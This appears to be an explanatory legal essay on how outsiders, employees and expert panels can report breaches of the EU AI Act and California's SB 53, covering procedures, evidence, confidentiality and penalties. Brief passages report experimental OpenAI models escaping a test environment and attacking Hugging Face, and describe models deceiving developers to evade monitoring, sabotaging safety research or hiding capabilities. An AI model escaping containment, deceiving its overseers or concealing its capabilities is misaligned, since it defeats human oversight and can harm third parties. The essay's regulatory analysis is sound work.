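# Third-party complaints about breaches of AI rules, and what fact-finding can establish

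## What a complaint about an AI rule is

A complaint about an AI rule is a statement to a public or international body that a named developer or state is breaking a rule on artificial intelligence, and a request that the body act. The person or organisation that files it is the complainant. A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on another company's model might tell the European Commission that the model's developer never supplied the technical information required by EU law. A campaign group might tell a state attorney general that a developer released a model without running the safety tests it had promised. Neither complainant is asking for damages or has to prove the whole case, because the body does most of the proving if it takes up the complaint.

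Complaints of this kind are new because the rules are new. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

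Much of this law concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models of their time. Lawmakers define its scope more precisely by training compute, capability or the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. At that level, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products) poses systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties. California reserves its heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, which the National Law Review describes as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year, including affiliates. A complaint may therefore depend first on whether the rule covers the model, and outsiders can seldom check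 how much compute its training used.

### Lawsuits, whistleblowing, incident reports and bug reports

A complainant hands a matter to an authority and loses control of it; the authority may investigate, wait, or do nothing. In a lawsuit, the claimant runs the case and usually pays for it, and the court has to decide it if the claim is in order. Outsiders who want AI rules enforced often have no option but to complain. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act contains no private right of action, so nobody can sue a developer simply for breaching the Act, although people can sue under other EU law when the same conduct violates their rights. In California, only the attorney general can bring enforcement actions for SB 53's civil penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Where people have a right to sue, they keep it after complaining. The European Commission's *Recital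 170*, an explanatory passage from the AI Act's preamble, describes the right to complain as additional to other remedies.

Whistleblower reports come from insiders, meaning people with a professional connection to the company. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible to use the channel that the Commission opened in November 2025. They may stay anonymous because they could lose a job or a contract, whereas the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires outside complainants to identify themselves and give contact details. The larger difference is that an engineer may have seen the test logs, while a campaign group usually has to infer a breach from published documents and the model's public behaviour.

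An incident report describes an event and normally comes from the developer, under a legal duty. According to McGuireWoods, SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that files a report does not thereby admit to breaking a rule, since a serious incident can happen even at a company that followed all of them. Companies can also break rules for years without an incident. California blurs the distinction between incident reports and complaints somewhat by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same state office, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records. But a person who uses that route is reporting that something happened, and alleging that the developer broke the law is a further step.

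People report bugs and flaws to the developer so that it can fix them. A security researcher who finds that a certain phrasing defeats a model's safeguards will typically tell the company privately and give it time to fix the problem. Such a report need not involve any rule, but the finding may later become evidence if someone argues that the law required a safeguard that could withstand that phrasing.

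### The rules a complaint can rest on

A complaint under a rule can only be about something the rule covers. Critics of SB 53 told CalMatters (2025) that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and the perpetuation of racism and sexism, and that the law does not cover the systems governments use to score people for welfare or fraud. A grievance about any of these may be justified and still have no basis in SB 53.

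A complaint has the clearest basis when it alleges a breach of a statute. A developer breaches a statute by failing to do what it requires, and sometimes a state can too. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that every EU member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether AI systems on the market follow the AI Act. A government that appoints none is in breach. Accusing a state of failing to enforce is harder, because the accusation holds only if the law requires the authority to act rather than merely allowing it to. For example, in the text of California's SB 53 that CounselStack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public, so an official who leaves a citizen's report unread has not broken the law.

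SB 53 also makes a company's own promises legally binding. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Developers first published these voluntarily, but the statute now requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Complainants can read the promises on the company's website and compare them with what the company did. But because the company writes the promises it will be held to, it has a reason to keep them vague. If a framework were broken, the developer would be the party in breach. Someone complaining that California had failed to enforce a framework would again have to show that the state had a duty to do so, and the attorney general's power to seek penalties is probably not such a duty.

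Voluntary codes are a weaker basis for a complaint. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, explains in detail how providers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta the prominent holdout. A signatory that departs from the code has broken a commitment, but the legal obligation comes from the Act, so a complainant would do better to cite the relevant article of the Act and use the code as evidence of what compliance looks like. That approach also works against a company that never signed. A state cannot breach such a code by failing to enforce it, though it may breach the underlying Act.

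The parties to an international agreement on AI are states, so a developer ordinarily cannot breach one. An example is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. A complaint under such an agreement has to be that a government promised to do something, such as pass a law or enforce an existing one, and did not. Whether an outsider can make that complaint depends on whether the agreement sets up a body to receive it.

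Many rules have no such body. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for AI governance, tabulates the routes open to the public under a series of instruments, several from North Carolina. It finds no complaint route and no individually enforceable right under that state's Responsible Use Framework, which directs how agencies use AI. A proposed North Carolina bill on AI safety incidents would require developers to report to the attorney general, but it also has no procedure for individuals.

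### From filing to follow-up

Complaint procedures vary a good deal in detail but share much the same six-stage outline. Some bodies merge two of the stages or make one discretionary.

1. Filing. The complainant names the accused, the rule and the events. The European Commission's tool for complaints about AI systems asks for the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement.
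2. Admissibility, which means the conditions a complaint must meet before the body looks at its substance. A typical set appears in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A downstream provider is a company that builds its own AI system on another company's model. It must explain why it qualifies as one, give reasons, and include enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. An inadmissible complaint may still be true; the body has simply not asked.
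3. Reply by the accused. The developer or state answers the allegation. It may deny the events, or admit them and argue that the rule did not forbid them, and which of the two it chooses determines most of what follows.
4. Fact-finding. The body gathers documents, questions people, runs or commissions tests, and may send the company a request for information, which is a formal demand for answers or records.
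5. Outcome. This can be a rejection, a negotiated change, an order or a fine. Some international bodies publish a factual record, which sets out the relevant facts without deciding whether anyone broke the law.
6. Follow-up. Someone checks later whether the accused did what the outcome called for. Without this stage a developer can agree to everything and change nothing.

### Fact, law and the mixed question

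Fact-finding settles some disputes completely but does little to resolve others. Suppose a neighbour reports a driver for speeding on a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour. A good radar reading more or less settles how fast the car was going, which is a question of fact. But it can't settle whether the limit applies to a doctor driving to an emergency, because that is a question of law.

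If the charge is instead driving too fast for the conditions, someone has to find out how fast the car was going, how hard it was raining and how many children were on the pavement, and also decide what the rule expects of a careful driver. This is a mixed question because it requires both facts and an interpretation of the rule, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the driver broke the rule.

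A finding of fact is a conclusion about what happened, what exists or what was said, not about whether it broke a rule. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be, varies from body to body. In an AI case, whether a developer had published its safety framework by a given date is a question of fact. Whether a company "places a model on the market" by letting only its own staff use it is a question of law. Whether the safeguards on a released model were adequate is a question of both fact and law, and most of the accusations people care about also involve both.

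How much an investigation can settle by facts alone therefore depends heavily on how the rule is worded. If a framework commits the developer to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, investigators can establish whether the developer did so. If it commits the developer to "suitable" safeguards, they can establish every detail of the safeguards and still have to judge whether those were suitable. The wording of the EU's code is closer to the second kind. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that it lets providers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", so long as they justify the choice. Even deciding which rules apply can be a mixed question. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study, completed before the text of the AI Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI in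 one of the planned risk categories.

### Why regulators need outsiders

Authorities learn of breaches through information that companies must send them, alerts from outside, and their own investigations. The information from companies has an obvious weakness because it comes from the party suspected of the breach, and a legal duty to report does not remove that weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group whose work fed into SB 53, cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests a system that combines voluntary reports from downstream users with mandatory reports from developers.

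An authority needs staff to investigate on its own initiative. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 against a target of 140, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Those staff also cover subjects such as robotics and "AI for Societal Good".

Outsiders see other things, such as what a model does to its users or what a business customer never received. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) discusses audits by researchers and civil society, including work on Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system, which was biased against immigrants. But the paper also finds that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no access to data, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to show them.

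*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) assesses 480 AI incidents against several sets of rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applied to 219 of them, and in 92.2 percent of those the public evidence was too thin to determine whether anyone had complied. The study rightly separates "insufficient evidence" from non-compliance, since missing paperwork may mean a failure of governance or only a failure to publish. Somebody with the power to demand the paperwork could often tell which. The case for complaints is that outsiders can report problems they notice but cannot prove, and authorities that had not noticed those problems can then compel the proof.

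The first version of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, made almost no use of complaints. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that market surveillance authorities would rely mainly on a chain of notifications. Users of AI systems, meaning the organisations that deploy them, would tell providers about malfunctions, and providers would tell the authority. People affected by the systems had no place in this chain. They had no right to sue and, unlike under the GDPR, no right to complain to the authority. Consumer groups could not complain on their behalf. The EU's data protection bodies had already called the absence of these individuals from the proposal a "blind spot".

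General Commission guidance already told member states to let consumers submit complaints about products and to follow them up. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the binding law required much less, since authorities only needed some procedure for complaints and had to weigh them like any other source of information. Their deeper objection was that only those with obligations under the draft AI Act could challenge an authority's decisions. A company could contest a penalty, but a person harmed by an authority's failure to act had no way to challenge it. They noted that elsewhere in EU law, complaints had been pivotal in putting pressure on regulators reluctant to confront powerful technology firms. They cited Maximillian Schrems, whose complaint about Facebook to the Irish data protection regulator led the EU's highest court in 2015 to strike down the main arrangement for sending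 personal data to the United States.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did not claim that a right to complain would be enough. Data protection law suffered from "inaction and paralysis" even with such a right, so they expected the draft AI Act, which had none, to do worse. They offered the EU's Timber Regulation as a modest model. Under it, authorities must accept "substantiated concerns" from civil society and should try to check the companies concerned. The Act as adopted added a right for any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires the authority to take such complaints "into account", which is close to the loose duty that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already found inadequate.

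## Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act gives a broadly worded general right to complain, but in practice this right works for complaints about AI systems and mostly fails for complaints about the models they are built on. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component inside it, and thousands of products may share one. The duties that matter most to people worried about frontier AI, such as testing for severe risks, apply to models.

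The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, changes which authority supervises which systems. It doesn't amend any of the articles between 77 and 95, so the provisions there on complaints, whistleblowers and alerts still read as they did in 2024.

### Complaints about AI systems

Complaints about most AI systems go to a national authority. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, notes that each country sets up its own mechanisms for handling them, so the form and the reply may differ between countries.

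The AI Office itself handles complaints about two groups of systems. The first is systems whose provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, such as YouTube, TikTok or Google Search. The amended Article 75 leaves some systems in the first group with national authorities: those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

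The AI Office can normally act only against providers. If an employer uses a developer's chatbot to do something that the Act prohibits, a complaint about the employer goes to the national authority, while a complaint about the developer would go to the AI Office. Complainants could easily choose the wrong authority, and the official guidance doesn't help much. PPC Land found that the complaints tool's page omits the law's exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may pass a misdirected complaint to the right national authority, or to a body that protects fundamental rights, if the complainant has consented beforehand.

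Almost anyone can use the AI Act complaints tool. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations among the possible complainants. They fill in a form under their own names, in any official EU language, and may attach documents. The AI Office gives them a reference number, treats the complaint confidentially and tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. The Commission's description of the tool mentions no deadline for deciding complaints within that remit.

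The range of possible complaints is also narrower than it will be in a few years. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A job applicant rejected by a ranking program in autumn 2026 can file a complaint under Article 85, but the duties most relevant to her case do not yet apply. Until the high-risk duties apply, complaints must rest mainly on the Act's prohibitions, most of which have applied since February 2025, and on the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026. These rules require, for example, that chatbot users be told they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious.

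### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Articles 53 to 55 contain most of the duties of general-purpose model providers. Only downstream providers can formally complain about breaches of these duties, under Article 89(2). The European Commission published the channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026, two days before it gained the power to investigate and fine model providers. The channel covers technical documentation, the information a model provider must pass to its customers, copyright policy and the public summary of training data. For the most advanced models, it also covers evaluations, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

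A downstream provider can complain about duties that the model's developer does not owe to it in particular. For example, a small firm that sells a legal research tool can file a formal complaint about the documentation it receives from the developer. It can also file one about whether the developer tested the model for help with biological weapons, even though the firm has no greater interest in that testing than anyone else.

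The firm completes and signs the Commission's template, then emails it with the reasons for its complaint and any supporting documents. It cannot file anonymously, and the complaint must concern a provider that has placed its model on the EU market. The firm receives a reference number, and the AI Office tells it if the complaint is ineligible or outside the office's remit.

That last condition probably matters more here than in the general tool, because the complainant depends on the company it accuses. PPC Land describes filing as as much a commercial decision as a legal one, since the accused company can read the file naming the complainant, and the Commission keeps that file for ten years after closing it. Before the channel existed, a firm unhappy with its supplier's answers had little recourse beyond its bargaining power. But a firm whose whole product runs on one supplier's model may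 still prefer to stay silent or switch suppliers.

### Reports from employees and alerts from the scientific panel

Insiders, unlike complainants, can stay anonymous by using the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The European Commission describes a secure inbox through which whistleblowers can send documents, follow the progress of a report and answer questions without revealing who they are. The tool covers providers of general-purpose models and the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Latvijas Banka lists breaches of the general-purpose model duties among the possible subjects of a report, so employees can report breaches that outsiders cannot formally complain about.

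Legal protection comes from Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, which applies the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers, said this protection against retaliation would start in August 2026. It also said a whistleblower needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when reporting it. An engineer who honestly misreads a test log and reports the test as inadequate should therefore keep protection even if the test turns out to have been adequate.

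The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. It has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for being classified as having systemic risk. The alert must name a contact point at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the board of member states' representatives, the Commission may choose to use its powers to assess the matter.

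Unlike a complaint, an alert reports a danger, which may exist even if the provider has done everything required of it. The panel can therefore issue an alert about a model without showing a breach. But if a provider has skipped a required step and no concrete risk is visible yet, the panel has no obvious ground for an alert.

### The gap for campaign groups

A campaign group appears to have no formal route of its own for complaining that a frontier developer never carried out the risk assessment that Article 55 requires. The group can use the complaints tool, but the tool excludes Articles 53 to 55. A separate channel for downstream providers covers those articles, but the group can use it only if it sells a product built on the model. National authorities can't help much, because the Commission has exclusive competence over the rules for general-purpose models.

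Arguably, it should have one already, because Article 85 covers any infringement of the Act, and breaching Article 55 is plainly an infringement. But complaints under Article 85 go to the "relevant" market surveillance authority. The AI Office has the role of such an authority for the AI systems it supervises, whereas it supervises models under a separate part of the Act that has its own complaint provision, Article 89(2). On that reading, legislators chose to give only downstream providers the right to complain about models. This is probably the better reading of the Act's structure, and the design of the Commission's form fits it, though it gives the words "any infringement" a narrower meaning than they seem to have. The Commission also refers users to frequently asked questions on the scope and handling of complaints. Such guidance might make the Office more accommodating, but it couldn't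 create a right that the Act doesn't contain.

The group can still write to the AI Office. A Commission official said the Office would monitor concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission doesn't need a formal complaint before it asks a company questions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets the procedure for cases against model providers, allows it to use its investigative powers even before it opens proceedings. A well-documented letter could therefore lead to the same request for information as a complaint. However, the rules on model cases give the letter's author no right to a reply and no right to comment if the Commission drops the matter.

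Groups may also try to get round the restriction. They could send evidence to members of the scientific panel, whose alerts may include information the panel has gathered itself, or help a willing start-up prepare a complaint. A group might even release a real product built on the model and claim to be a downstream provider, since the Commission's description of the channel sets no minimum size or age for such a firm. The Commission would no doubt examine that claim closely.

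Another option is to complain about the developer's own chatbot, which is a system within the AI Office's remit. This works only if the chatbot breaks a rule that already applies, such as the duty to disclose that it is a machine. It may still be worth doing, because evidence about the chatbot could perhaps support a case about the model. Under the amended Act, information from such an investigation can be used only for the purposes of the Act, but the model duties are part of the same Act.

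### One suspected breach and four people who report it

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a frontier model in the EU, together with a chatbot built on it. Its system card, the report on tests and risks that companies usually publish at release, describes an evaluation of whether the model can help with cyberattacks. Users then find that the chatbot carries out attacks that such an evaluation should have caught. They suspect that the developer evaluated only an earlier version, not the one it released.

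A citizen who notices this can use the complaints tool to describe the attacks, name the country and attach screenshots. But the AI Office can tell her that the complaint is outside the tool's scope, because the duty to evaluate the model is in Article 55. She can still send her screenshots informally to the people who supervise models, who may be interested in them. Neither the complaint nor the informal message obliges anyone to find out which version the developer tested.

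A start-up that sells a coding assistant built on the model can complain under Article 89(2). It explains how its product uses the model, cites the system card and adds records of the model's behaviour in its own product. This evidence is not much better than the citizen's, because the start-up has no access to the developer's test logs either. But its complaint is formal, and if the Commission opens proceedings because of it, the start-up can comment before the Commission closes them without a decision against the developer. However, the developer may learn which customer reported it.

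An employee on the evaluation team might know the answer. She can upload the test log through the whistleblower tool, show that its version number doesn't match the release, and stay anonymous while the AI Office asks follow-up questions. Of the four, only she is likely to bring proof of what happened rather than grounds for suspicion. She also takes the largest personal risk, because she is much easier to identify if only five people could open the log.

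A member of the scientific panel would have to persuade the panel to act, since only the panel as a whole can issue an alert. The alert would focus on the attacks and how much damage they could do across the EU. The panel would not need to establish whether the developer tested the wrong version, though that would be useful background. If the Commission took up the alert, it could demand documents or test the model, and so learn whether the developer had evaluated the right version.

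The AI Office therefore receives four reports of the same event: an ineligible complaint, an eligible complaint, an anonymous leak and a warning about risk. The Office would benefit from reading them together, but each has different consequences under the Act.

### What a complainant can expect

A market surveillance authority only has to take an Article 85 complaint "into account", so it could read the complaint, consider it less urgent than other work and do nothing further. It would be hard to show that the authority had breached this duty. The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers without changing the duty. Under the new Article 75a, the Office may, but need not, use its powers after receiving a complaint, even before it opens an investigation.

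National authorities get better treatment from the AI Office than citizens do. If a national authority has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach by a system that the Office supervises, it can send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it intends to act and, if not, why. It must also report major developments and the outcome. A citizen or campaign group might therefore do better to persuade its national authority to send a request than to complain directly to the Office, although this route covers only systems, not models.

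The accused company has the strongest position. Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The company can also see the file and challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. It is reasonable for a company facing a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover to have more rights than the person who reported it, but the gap is still striking because the complainant has so few.

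Among complainants, only downstream providers have a right to be heard before a case closes. Article 6 of the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to hear a downstream provider before closing proceedings that began with that provider's complaint. The right does not arise if the Commission never opens proceedings, and the provider can comment on the closure but cannot block it. For AI systems, the amended Act lets the AI Office close proceedings by a decision and does not mention hearing the person whose Article 85 complaint prompted them. The Office must publish the decision, so the complainant may learn the result only from the published text.

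A complainant who thinks the AI Office has handled a matter badly can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. PPC Land reports that, under the privacy statement for the downstream channel, complaint files may be sent to the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman can criticise the Office and recommend a different course but cannot order it to investigate a developer.

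Confidentiality is limited too, because a model provider's right to defend itself includes access to the file. Under the Implementing Regulation, people who voluntarily give documents to the Commission in proceedings against a provider agree that the provider may get access to them. But access begins only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The provider receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. Full copies go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents to their client. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document even from them if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

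These protections require some work from whoever supplied the documents. The Commission may set a deadline for marking the confidential parts and explaining why they are confidential. If nobody meets it, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A large company has lawyers to do this, but a five-person start-up may not. A document can also identify its source even with the name removed, for instance by describing a test that only one customer ran. The regulation protects confidential information in general but has no separate rule for concealing who provided it.

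### The draft rules for AI systems

In October 2026 the Commission proposed corresponding rules for cases about AI systems under the new Articles 75c and 75d. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft covers access to the file, business secrets and the time limits for fines. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The public could comment from 12 October to 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation before the end of the year.

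The long time limits could help complainants, since outsiders often discover a breach well after it occurred. Access to the file is more delicate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* on 19 November. It broadly supported the proposed safeguards for file access and the rules on time limits, but wanted stronger protection for third parties who give information to the Commission and equal procedural treatment on time limits.

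The Institute is right to single out informants. A company under investigation has to hand over information when the Commission formally demands it, but an outsider can decide not to get involved. If potential informants believe the accused will work out who they are, many will keep their evidence to themselves, and the investigators will depend more on what the company provides. Some conflict between protecting informants and being fair to the company is unavoidable, because a company can't answer a document it hasn't seen, and an informant may be mistaken or may be a competitor who wants to cause trouble. Showing sensitive documents only to outside advisers is a sensible compromise for trade secrets, but it does less for a customer or an employee whose main fear is being identified.

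### Whether the public should be able to complain about models

The first months of enforcement suggest that the AI Office can begin work without waiting for complaints. It sent its first requests for information to model providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. A missing summary is easy to spot because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

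Nobody seems to have publicised a complaint filed through any of these channels since August 2026. This is only weak evidence that there have been none, because the Office handles complaints confidentially and a complaint it sets aside before opening proceedings may leave no public record.

Opponents of a wider right to complain can point to the AI Office's limited staff. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its new powers actively, argued that the Office should concentrate on the few providers developing the most capable models. Thousands of complaints from the public could pull staff away from those providers and towards whatever had most recently made the news. Many complainants could also offer little more than suspicion,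 because the companies hold most of the evidence on model testing. People can already alert the Office to a problem by informal letter.

One argument for a wider right to complain is that the people harmed by a model may never have bought anything from its developer. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital and its patients suffer. The firms that are allowed to complain have a commercial reason not to, and employees, who know more, risk more by complaining. Political pressure is another argument for a wider right. Soares describes American criticism of EU digital enforcement, including President Trump's threat of a "very big price" after a fine on Google. The Commission may sometimes be tempted to leave an American developer alone, and it can do so more quietly if nobody outside has a right to an answer.

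I​n my​ view​

 the staffing objection is strong against a duty to investigate every complaint and much weaker against a right to file one. The Commission could apply the admissibility conditions it already has for downstream providers, which require reasons and enough information to assess the allegation, and reject whatever falls short. It could then owe the remaining complainants what it already owes national authorities in cases about AI systems: an answer within four months, with reasons if it decides not to act. Writing those reasons would take staff time, and companies might use campaign groups to make trouble for their rivals. But the Office would remain free to choose its cases, and a group that had documented a plausible breach of Article 55 would at least find out why nobody was pursuing it.

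## Complaints under US state laws on frontier AI

A campaign group that suspects a frontier developer of breaking its safety promises has a firmer legal basis for complaining in California than in the EU, because SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding. However, the statute provides hardly any procedure for complaints. The group can write to the Attorney General, but the statute gives it no complaint form and no right to an answer.

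### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists what a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The statute doesn't specify the thresholds or safeguards. A developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

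When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card, which an outsider can check against the framework. Catastrophic risk here covers only death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

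SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework and then departs from it has still, on the face of the text, failed to comply.

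Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A complainant who can't read a redacted test result can therefore tell the Attorney General which passage to request, and the developer should still have it.

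Outsiders see even less of how companies use models internally. Developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. A California Legislature analysis of the bill shows that an earlier version would have made such assessments public. The change matters a good deal because in July 2026, OpenAI models that were still experimental broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

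### Where outsiders and employees can report

A report from the public to the Office of Emergency Services must give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies as critical and say whether it involved internal use of a model. Few events do qualify. The statute's definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
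- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Skipping a promised test causes none of these, so the Office of Emergency Services is the wrong place to report it. Even the attack on Hugging Face apparently fell outside the definition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody had died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

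A member of the public who reports an incident may never learn the outcome. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summary that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

The better place to report an alleged breach of a framework is the Attorney General's general reporting page. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release about its inquiry into OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office invited anyone with information on the cybersecurity incident under investigation or similar ones to use that page. It also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. But the office only invited tips, and SB 53 sets no deadline for dealing with them.

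SB 53 offers more to employees than to outsiders, but its protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has breached the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An employee can sue the company for retaliation, so this is one of the few parts of SB 53 that someone other than the Attorney General can enforce.

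The legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. A self-employed tester who spends three months attacking a model's safeguards may know as much as anyone on staff, and she could use the EU's whistleblower tool, but SB 53 doesn't protect her. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations to a government agency. Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 53 as protecting disclosures to regulators or employers. It doesn't protect an engineer who gives a campaign group a test log to strengthen its complaint.

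### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it publishes no framework, breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited statement or fails to report an incident. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum for model providers is 3 percent. The total could still be substantial if a court counted many violations, but it is unsettled how courts would count them.

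California's SB 53 leaves penalties to the Attorney General. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), so a person injured by a model has to rely on ordinary law. SB 53 also stops cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which rules out a local complaint route in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

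### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A "High" rating roughly means that a model could help someone cause significant harm through cyberattacks. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

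The Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, published by Fortune on 10 February. According to Nolan, the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities, rather than to stop criminals from using it. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had rated the model "High" but did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

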